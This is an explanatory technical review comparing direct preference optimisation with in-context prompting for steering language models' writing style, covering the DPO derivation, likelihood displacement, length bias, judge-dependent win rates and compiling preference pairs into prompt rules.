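# Direct preference optimisation compared with in-context learning for steering language models toward text people prefer

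## Preferences, prompts and fine-tuning: the basic terms

A language model is a program that continues text. Users usually want it to write in a particular way, such as briefly, politely, in a house style, or in the manner of one author. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and in-context learning are two ways to make it do so. DPO is a training method that uses pairs of texts in which somebody judged one better than the other. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that texts like the better one become more probable relative to texts like the worse one. With in-context learning, the user puts examples of the wanted text, or rules that describe it, into the prompt. These change the output for as long as they stay there, without changing the weights.

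Both methods can start from the same set of human judgements, so anyone who has such a set can choose between them. DPO requires a training run, but the resulting model then follows the preference without instructions in the prompt. A prompt takes minutes to write and can be removed at once, but it takes up space in every request. It is harder to say how much data each method needs, how closely each fits the particular people who supplied the judgements, and how each affects the variety of the output. This section defines the terms needed to answer those questions.

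### A model as a distribution over responses

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. It builds the response from tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of the parts:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Software draws a response at random from this distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses. In-context learning replaces $x$ with a longer prompt without changing $\pi$, whereas DPO replaces $\pi$ and leaves the prompt unchanged.

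A *base model* has been trained only to predict text. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model that has been trained further to follow requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a hand-picked example of the difference. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, the base model GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while its instruction-tuned version, InstructGPT, wrote the story. GPT-3's response was a plausible continuation of the text, since writing prompts on the web often appear in lists.

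### Two drafts of one email

Suppose Sam asks a model for a short email telling a client, Dana, that a report due on Tuesday will arrive on Thursday. The model writes two drafts.

> **Draft A.** Hi Dana, the report needs two more days, so you'll have it on Thursday. Sorry about the wait. Sam

> **Draft B.** Dear Dana, I hope this email finds you well. I am writing to inform you that, owing to circumstances beyond our control, the report will now reach you on Thursday. Thank you for your patience and understanding. Kind regards, Sam

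Sam picks Draft A. The request, Draft A marked as *chosen* and Draft B marked as *rejected* together make a *preference pair*, and Sam is the *annotator*. The pair alone doesn't show why Sam chose Draft A. He might have chosen it because it is shorter, apologises, uses a contraction or skips the stock opening. The pair also doesn't show whether he liked A slightly better or strongly disliked B. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, also lists this limitation for pairwise data.

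Sam could have given other kinds of guidance. A *demonstration* is an example of the text he wants, which he writes or edits himself, with no rejected alternative beside it. In a written instruction ("lead with the new date, skip the pleasantries"), he states the reason for his preference, but only as far as he can put his taste into words. He could also put a few demonstrations in a prompt, making it a few-shot prompt, or have a model derive a list of rules, called a *compiled specification*, from many of his choices.

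Comparisons have a practical advantage over demonstrations because people often find it easier to say which of two texts is better than to write a good one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO. A pair can also teach a model something that the better text alone does not. In *Olmo 3*, a report on a family of fully open models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate responses from Qwen3-32B, a stronger-than-average outside model, and its average score on a set of benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. They then used responses from the same source as the chosen halves of pairs, with responses from a far weaker model as the rejected halves, and DPO raised the average to 72.9. They suspect that copying the chosen responses no longer helped a model that had already seen better ones, but that the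 model could still learn from how they differed from the rejected ones. The benchmarks mostly test mathematics, code and knowledge, so the result is not much evidence about readers' tastes.

Preference labels can come from hired contractors or, increasingly, from models. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO data for Olmo 3 include 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Nobody compared the two responses in these pairs; the larger model's response was assumed to be better. GPT-4.1 judged other pairs in this line of work. The training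 data therefore don't always record which text people prefer.

### From reward models to DPO

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is the simplest way to change the weights. The trainer supplies a prompt and a target response, and each update makes the target more probable, token by token. For Sam's email, SFT would raise the probability of Draft A and would not use Draft B.

With any training method, the trainer can update all the weights or only a small addition to them. The addition is usually a *low-rank adapter*, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. The trainer freezes each original weight matrix $W$ that is being adapted and adds two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product $BA has the same shape as $W$. The model computes with $W + BA$, but training changes only $B$ and $A$. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds 65,536, or 256 times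 fewer. For GPT-3, adapters can reduce the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. Adapters let people with modest hardware do preference training, and make it practical to keep a separate adapter for each writer or client.

DPO grew out of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT. RLHF begins with SFT on demonstrations. Next, the trainer fits a separate *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores, while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that the separate reward model is unnecessary, because the language model's own probabilities,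 measured against a frozen copy of itself (the *reference model*), can replace the reward. Training then only requires minimising a single loss over the pairs. A setting called *beta* controls how strongly that loss penalises departures from the reference model, and a small beta permits large ones. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that it took until that autumn to find data and settings that worked, after which models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 spread the method widely. Both methods are still used. *Limite 1B* (2026) used one pass of DPO with 140 updates of 128 pairs each, about 18,000 pairs in all. *Rufus-Air* (2026) instead used reinforcement learning with a reward model, so that the model trained on responses it was currently writing rather than on a fixed set of old ones.

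### Why a prompted model is rarely free of preference training

Developers of instruction-tuned models typically run SFT and then some form of preference training before release, so a prompted model has usually had preference training already. Olmo 3 Instruct, for example, goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The DPO stage raised the 32-billion-parameter version's score from 42.2 to 69.7 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model compares chat responses with those of a fixed opponent. Someone who puts three of Sam's emails into a prompt for the released model is therefore steering a model that DPO has already shaped. An experiment that compares "DPO" with "prompting" on this model is comparing a second round of preference training with a prompt given to a model that has already had the first round.

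Base models are a cleaner, though imperfect, starting point. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that developers increasingly mix instructions and question-answer pairs into the late stages of training on raw text, and Ettinger and colleagues did so deliberately.

Earlier preference training may also make prompting less effective. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models toward one side of disagreements over cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism, using SFT, DPO and RLHF in turn. As training went on, the models became harder to steer to the other side even with an explicit instruction, largely because they could no longer recognise which answer matched it. The training data were deliberately one-sided, so ordinary instruction-tuned models are probably less affected, but earlier training could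 still partly explain a weak result for prompting.

### Why win rates do not travel between studies

Most comparisons of the two methods report a *win rate*, the share of response pairs in which one method's output is judged better than another's, usually with a tie counting as half a win. Because human readers are slow and expensive, the judgement often comes from a *judge model*, a language model that is given the prompt and both responses and picks the better one. A win rate depends on the opponent, the prompts and the judge, so a figure of 60% is not an absolute measure of quality.

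A model's win rate depends on its opponent, the test prompts and the judge. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, contractors preferred InstructGPT's output to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. The choice of test prompts can matter more than the opponent. Rafailov and colleagues trained a DPO model to summarise posts from the forum Reddit, and its summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, but on news articles the same model won only 36% of the time. They also compared DPO summaries with those from an RLHF model, changing only the judge. GPT-4 chose the DPO summaries 47% of the time when asked which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when the question also mentioned concision. Human raters chose them 58% of the time.

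Newer judges have not removed the problem. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five recent models re-judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot responses on which users had already voted, then ranked the nine systems by each judge's verdicts and by the users' votes. Agreement between each judge's ranking and the users' ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had the same judge assess the same responses twice under the same instructions. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. These changes barely affect an average over 500 prompts, but they add a lot of noise if each verdict becomes a preference pair for training.

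A score of 70% in one paper and 60% in another does not show which of two methods is better. Comparisons within a single study that keeps the opponent, prompts and judge fixed are more reliable, although Han and Kim's results leave open whether a different judge would have reversed the ranking.

### Three meanings of overfitting to annotators

Critics often say that preference training overfits to annotators, meaning that the model learns quirks of its training data that do not carry over to other readers. This criticism covers several different faults, and fixing one may not help with another.

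*Memorising pairs.* A model may learn the particular texts in its data instead of the preference they reflect. After training on Sam's pair, it might announce a two-day delay to clients who are expecting no report. Ouyang and colleagues saw a version of this in their reward model. When they shuffled the pairs from all their rankings together as if they were independent, the same response appeared in different pairs, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Treating all the pairs from one ranking as a single item fixed the problem. Testing on new prompts can reveal memorisation, and more varied data usually reduce it.

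A model that absorbs the tastes of a small pool of annotators can handle new prompts well but write for the wrong readers. If every annotator works in Sam's office, the model may learn that all clients like first names. Ouyang and colleagues tested for this with contractors who had supplied no training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. In a related test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of contractors outside it 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, but the new contractors came from the same hiring firms as the old ones, so the test is better evidence about new individuals than about new kinds of reader.

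DPO can turn a majority preference into almost the only output, even with unlimited data from a perfectly representative panel. Suppose six clients in ten prefer Draft A, and the reference model gives both drafts equal probability. A model that fits these judgements exactly under DPO produces A and B in the ratio $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. With beta at 1, the ratio is 1.5 to 1, the same split as among the clients. With beta at 0.1, one of the settings that Rafailov and colleagues tried, it is about 58 to 1, so the four clients in ten who wanted the formal email almost never get it. Dierking and colleagues describe the same amplification of slight majorities as a general hazard of preference training.

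### Kinds of diversity

That last fault is also a loss of *output diversity*, a term with several meanings. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a review of how researchers use the term, Dhingra (2026) points out that variety is welcome in brainstorming but a defect in answers to a factual question, so a low diversity score is not necessarily bad.

Researchers can compare a model's answers to one prompt or its answers to different prompts. If Sam asks for the Dana email twenty times, the differences among the twenty drafts are diversity among answers to one prompt. If he asks once each for the Dana email, a birthday note and a resignation letter, the differences among the three are diversity across prompts. A model can have a lot of one kind of diversity and little of the other. It might write nearly the same Dana email every time but still adapt its writing to each new task, or it might vary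 its drafts of each letter but open all of them with an apology.

The other distinction is between wording and meaning. "You'll have it on Thursday" and "Expect the report two days late" share almost no words but tell Dana the same thing. They would rate as diverse on a score that counts distinct words or phrases, but not on one based on meaning. Dhingra cites work on longer texts, in which stories by language models differed in wording but kept repeating the same plots.

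## How DPO turns comparisons into changed weights

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective that RLHF uses. The derivation shows how preference pairs turn into changes to the weights. It also helps to explain why DPO can have the side effects of making answers longer and making the chosen responses themselves less likely.

### From choices to rewards

The derivation starts from a model of how people choose, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the *reward*. The chance that somebody prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between the two rewards:

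$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma$, the logistic function, converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. If six clients in ten prefer Draft A of Sam's email, its reward exceeds Draft B's by about 0.41, which is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4. (All logarithms here are natural.)

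Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change the predicted preference, so a comparison doesn't show whether both drafts were good or both were poor. The preference model also treats every choice as a noisy measurement of quality, so any irrelevant taste that all the annotators share becomes part of the reward.

### The best model for a given reward

RLHF looks for a model $\pi$ that earns a high reward while staying close to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

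$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over prompts and over the responses that $\pi$ generates. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those same responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as $\pi$ concentrates on text that the reference model rarely produces. Beta sets how much each unit of divergence lowers the objective.

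This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by beta and flipping the sign turns it into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise for each prompt is then $D_{\text{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*] - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, so minimising the total means minimising the divergence. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is $\pi^*$.

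The ideal model multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a beta of 0.1, this multiplication produces the 58-to-1 split between Sam's two drafts.

### Removing the reward

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{46}$ responses of just ten tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving the equation for the reward instead:

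$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human choice that contains only language models. Now write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and define the *implicit reward* of a response as

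$$s_\theta(y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Picking the weights that make the recorded choices most probable gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

The average is over the preference pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The difference between the two implicit rewards is the *margin*. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the implicit reward can express any reward the Bradley–Terry model allows, apart from a constant for each prompt that has no effect. They also gave a version for full rankings, so annotators who rank several responses don't have to split their lists into pairs.

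Computing the loss for a pair requires the log-probability of each response under both the trained model and the reference model.

### One update by hand

Take beta as 0.1 and suppose that, partway through training, the log-probability of Draft A is 2 higher than under the reference model and that of Draft B is 1 lower. Draft A is now about 7.4 times as probable as it was, and Draft B about 0.37 times. The margin is

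$$0.1 \times \big(2 - (-1)\big) = 0.3$$

The modelled probability that Sam prefers Draft A is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$, and the loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.554$. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693.

The gradient determines what the next update does. With $m$ for the margin, a single pair contributes

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

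Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the strength of the push. It equals the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice, which for Sam's pair is 0.426. A badly ranked pair therefore has far more influence than a well-ranked one:

| Margin | Modelled probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ |
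|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| −0.3 | 0.426 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

A pair that the model ranks wrongly by a margin of 3 counts about twenty times as much as one it ranks correctly by the same margin. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate. The weight never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the margin on pairs the model already ranks correctly. If the labels are unanimous, this widening has no finite limit.

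### Chosen responses can become less likely

If the log-probability of Draft A instead falls by 1 and that of Draft B by 4, the margin is $0.1 \times (-1 + 4) = 0.3$. The loss is again 0.554, but the model is now only 37% as likely as before to write the draft that Sam chose. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this fall in the chosen response's probability *likelihood displacement*.

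They produced it even with just one prompt and single-token answers. After DPO training to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability that the small model OLMo-1B gave to "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while "Yes" gained. A model stores a vector for each token, and a token becomes more probable as its vector lines up better with the model's internal state. DPO pushes that state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction cancels much of what the two words have in common, so the remainder can point towards an unrelated or opposite word and make that word more probable.

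The same thing happened on a realistic task, when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. Both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs, and the model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate did not drop when they kept only the 5% of pairs whose responses differed most in the model's internal representation. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the chosen response, to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering the pairs did.

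Displacement is often harmless. If the lost probability goes to a paraphrase of Draft A, no client will notice, and Razin and colleagues point out that DPO regularly improves general instruction-following despite displacement. Pairs about style may be riskier than most, since both drafts usually have the same content. The risky pairs would be hard to spot by eye, because the number of edits separating two responses did not predict displacement, while the similarity of the model's internal representations of them did.

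The effect can also grow with repeated passes through the data. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of Reddit summaries for four passes. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in every later pass. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Beta was only 0.01, so a model trained with a more usual value might take longer to get worse.

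Pipano and colleagues give a reason the penalty in the objective does not prevent this. The same DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective that penalises changes only to the responses in the data. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, which is nearly always true, the best solution to that objective leaves every response in the data at most 37% as probable as before.

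*DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on held-out test pairs too, so it is not confined to memorised examples. An SFT term may stop the probability of chosen responses from falling without making the model learn much from them. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which used such a term, the implicit reward of chosen responses stayed between −0.07 and 0.05 while that of rejected ones fell to −14.2.

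### Why answers grow longer

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a long response has more terms through which the margin can grow. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes the wordiness of DPO-trained models to this sensitivity to length, combined with data in which the chosen response is usually the longer one.

DPO can teach a model to write much longer answers even when the chosen responses in its training data are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used a dialogue dataset whose chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and whose rejected responses averaged 75.7, and a summary dataset with averages of 37.9 and 35.2. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of the training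 data, and smaller values of beta gave longer text. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the implicit reward barely correlates with length on the original pairs but correlates substantially with it on text that the trained model writes, so checking only the training pairs would miss the problem.

Judgements from real annotators produce a milder version of this effect. In *BA-DPO* (2026), Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi trained models on 30,847 judgements from 227 people. Average answers grew from 310 to 378 tokens in a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 289 to 385 in one with half a billion. But in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), DPO shortened one model's answers from 1,254 to 921 tokens and another's from 580 to 533. The starting model and the pairs seem to determine whether answers get longer or shorter. Sam chose the shorter draft, so he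 would be teaching the model to be brief, which is what he wants.

DPO can also pick up shared tastes other than length, which is just the easiest to measure. Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to responses and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour female names. DPO raised the probability of signing with a female name from about 0.5 to 0.96. But a taste in the labels doesn't always show in the output. The real annotators favoured Markdown formatting as strongly as they favoured length, and DPO did not increase its use by more than chance variation.

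The usual remedy for overlong answers is a length penalty in the loss. Park and colleagues found that penalised models had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries than plain DPO models that wrote equally long answers. When Ferrara and colleagues tried the same penalty, it removed most of the extra length but left the model favouring the shorter response.

### Old pairs and fresh pairs

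*Offline* training uses a fixed set of pairs, often written by other models. *On-policy* training uses pairs written by the model being trained or a recent copy of it. The loss works with either, but where the pairs come from affects how much the model learns.

DPO's closed-form solution rescales the reference model's probabilities, and a negligible probability usually stays negligible after rescaling. Suppose a response has a log-probability of −200 under the reference model, and training raises it to −150. The response is now $e^{50}$ times as probable, but the model will still never write it. At a beta of 0.1, the log-ratio of 50 adds 5 to the margin. If the rejected response's probability has not changed, the weight on the pair falls below 0.007, so the training signal has almost disappeared long before the model would produce the preferred response. *P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on models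 that take images as input, goes further, arguing that the gradient vanishes altogether for such responses. That overstates the problem, because every pair starts with a weight of 0.5.

A model can still pick up general features from text it would never write. The Olmo 3 team's pairs came from outside models, yet they raised their model's benchmark average. When the model that wrote the pairs was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues reduced the mismatch by first running SFT on the chosen responses. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes another approach, weighted preference optimisation, which keeps the old pairs and gives more influence to those that resemble the current model's output.

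The more thorough solution is to generate new pairs during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop in which the current model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and DPO updates the model using the best and worst responses as a pair. This requires a reward model, which DPO was meant to remove.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on user requests and varied how often they gave the latest weights to the copy that wrote the responses. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as judge and a correction for length, the model won 27.3% of comparisons before this training. Offline DPO raised this to 53.2%, DPO with new weights every ten updates to 81.6%, and DPO with new weights at every update to 83.1%. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO),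 a reinforcement learning method that favours responses scoring above their group's average, reached 75.2%.

The offline pairs in that experiment came from the model's own starting version, so the gap arose because the pairs became outdated as the model changed, not because the text was unfamiliar. Some of the gap may also reflect the new judgements that only the refreshed runs received. A reward model can supply unlimited judgements, but Sam would have to read more drafts after every few updates. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a less laborious compromise, in which the model writes one batch of pairs before training and the trainer mixes them with existing data.

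### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They compared it mainly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The first task was to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. GPT-2-large wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which gave six pairs per opening. A sentiment classifier determined which continuation in each pair was preferred, so the true reward was known. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence from the reference model, even compared with versions of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores.

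The experiment on Reddit summaries trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones in 61% of comparisons and PPO's in 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting for how randomly the model picks tokens). PPO's win rate fell sharply at higher temperatures, while DPO's was much steadier.

The dialogue task used 170,000 conversations between people and an assistant, and a model called Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen responses in the test set. It roughly matched generating 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scores highest, which takes far more compute. DPO also did as well as or better than in-context learning, which was tested by giving the untuned Pythia model two example conversations in its prompt. This is a weak baseline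 by current standards because the base model is small and the prompt contains very few examples. The result shows that DPO beat a minimal prompt in 2023, but it is little evidence of how DPO compares with prompting a modern instruction-tuned model.

### Variants and current use

Researchers have since proposed dozens of changes to the loss. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) trains toward a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs. SimPO, as *SteadyThought* (2026) explains, uses no reference model, averages the log-probability over tokens so that length matters less, and requires the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one by a set amount.

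How much the choice of algorithm matters depends on the starting model. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, models that had been through only SFT had win rates against GPT-4 of 18.3% after KTO, 34.6% after IPO, 38.5% after DPO and 47.0% after SimPO. Starting from an instruction-tuned model, all four methods gave win rates between 49.0% and 54.9%. This fits Lambert's view in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the algorithm matters far less than the initial model and the data.

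Lambert also reports that reinforcement learning usually slightly outperforms DPO in controlled comparisons. Developers still use DPO because it is simple and lets them try new data quickly. In 2025 and 2026 it is often one of several training stages, as in Olmo 3 Instruct, where it comes after SFT and before reinforcement learning. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains a model to carry out research tasks, stops after DPO. Its developers had the SFT model attempt each task several times, paired its two best attempts with its two worst, and ran DPO on about 21,000 of the resulting pairs. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) finds that RLHF still dominates work on human preferences, while reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers has driven progress in reasoning. Sums and computer programs can be checked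 automatically but the tone of an email can't, so preference pairs remain useful for style.

### What a user needs

To run DPO, a user must be able to change the model's weights, whereas a prompt works with any model the user can send text to. Users can download an open-weight model and train it on their own or rented hardware. For a closed model, they need the developer to offer a tuning service that accepts preference pairs as well as demonstrations. OpenAI added DPO to its service in December 2024, but such services cover only certain models and their terms change.

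DPO's hardware demands are moderate. Ferrara and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single A100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, using low-rank adapters for the 8-billion-parameter model. On-policy training used much more hardware in the work of Lanchantin and colleagues, who had 32 newer H200 processors for training and at least eight more to generate responses. Holding the reference model in memory beside the trained one roughly doubles the memory needed. Lambert notes that a trainer can avoid this by computing the reference log-probabilities once, before training starts. Using an adapter also avoids it, since switching the adapter off restores the reference model.

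Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for summaries, with batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of one millionth. A beta chosen for one version of the loss does not transfer to another. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used a beta of 5 for most of its models, but its loss averaged over tokens, which makes the log-ratios much smaller. The number of pairs a run needs depends on the task and where the pairs come from. Keeping some pairs out of training helps the user spot overfitting, and reading new outputs helps catch displacement and growing length, both of which can occur while the loss falls.

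DPO produces a new set of weights or an adapter, which someone has to store, load whenever the model runs, and retrain when the underlying model changes. If Sam wants warmer emails next month, he needs new comparison pairs and another training run.

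## How examples and rules in a prompt change the output

If Sam steers his model with a prompt, he can get warmer emails by changing a line. He can express his preferences in the prompt in several forms, which differ in how much of his judgement they convey and how much text they add to every request.

### Forms of preference prompting

The simplest form is a written instruction, such as "Keep client emails short, lead with the new date and skip the pleasantries." It takes a line or two, but Sam has to describe what he wants.

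With a demonstration, Sam doesn't have to describe what he wants. He pastes in his request about Dana's report, followed by Draft A, and asks for the next email to be written in the same manner. The draft has his tone, but it also has many irrelevant details, such as Dana's name and the two-day delay, and nothing in the prompt shows which features he cares about.

Showing both drafts, with Draft A labelled "preferred" and Draft B labelled "rejected", makes it clearer which features of Draft A the model should imitate. This is the same preference pair that DPO would train on. Draft A could lack a stock opening by accident, but the omission looks more deliberate next to Draft B, which has one. However, the pair takes more than twice the space of Draft A alone, and the model may copy the unwanted phrases from Draft B.

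If Sam has a large archive, the examples can change with each request. Search software finds the few old emails most similar to the new task, so a request about a late invoice brings up the email about the late report. Researchers have used both fixed and retrieved examples to make base models act as assistants. In 2023, Xiaochuang Han retrieved question-and-answer pairs for each new question, while a prompt called URIAL used three fixed pairs and some general instructions.

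A compiled specification drawn from a few dozen of Sam's choices might read:

> Write to clients in under 40 words. Put the new date in the first sentence. Use contractions. Apologise once. Do not open with a pleasantry.

Sam could have written this himself, but he only had to choose between drafts.

### Compiling pairs into rules

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, set out a procedure for compiling rules. In constitutional AI, a model judges texts by a written list of principles, the constitution. The inverse problem is to start from the judgements and find a short list of principles that reproduces them. Their procedure has five steps:

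1. A language model reads one pair at a time, along with the annotator's choice, and proposes several rules that would explain it. For Sam's pair these might be "choose the shorter email", "choose the email that apologises" and "choose the email that mentions Thursday".
2. Software groups rules with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one rule from each group, picked at random.
4. A model applies each remaining rule to all the pairs. For each pair it answers that the rule favours the first text, favours the second or is not relevant.
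5. Software discards rules that don't help to reproduce the choices, along with rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, and keeps the top few.

Suppose Sam has judged 20 pairs. "Choose the shorter email" is relevant to 18 of them and right on 15, so it scores 12 (15 right minus 3 wrong) and is kept. "Choose the email that apologises" is relevant to six and right on three, so it scores zero and is dropped. The rule about Thursday is also dropped, because it is relevant only to the original pair, 5% of the data.

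Step 4 tests the rules on the same pairs that produced them. Findeis and colleagues used held-out pairs only to test the finished list, and they gave the list to a judge model, not to a model that writes. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) adapted the procedure for writing. They check the rules on held-out pairs and turn those that pass into a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every request.

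Judge models already share many common human preferences, so their agreement with ordinary labels is weak evidence that the rules add anything. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed the labels in a set of human judgements, compiled rules from 65 of the reversed pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 66% of the time with the rules and 27% without them. Using 324 pairs for each half gave a similar result, 61% with the rules and 34% without. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same rules, so their effect also depends on the model's ability to follow them. Leaving out the testing and filtering steps lowered performance on every dataset, and by more than any other omission.

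Findeis and colleagues also compiled three rules for each of two chatbot users, from only 9 preference pairs for one and 12 for the other. Each user's rules helped the judge predict that user's choices but did not transfer well to the other. They had too few pairs to keep any for testing, so the rules may partly describe chance features of those pairs. They also warn that a rule can match somebody's choices without being the reason for them, and that quite different lists of rules may fit the same choices equally well.

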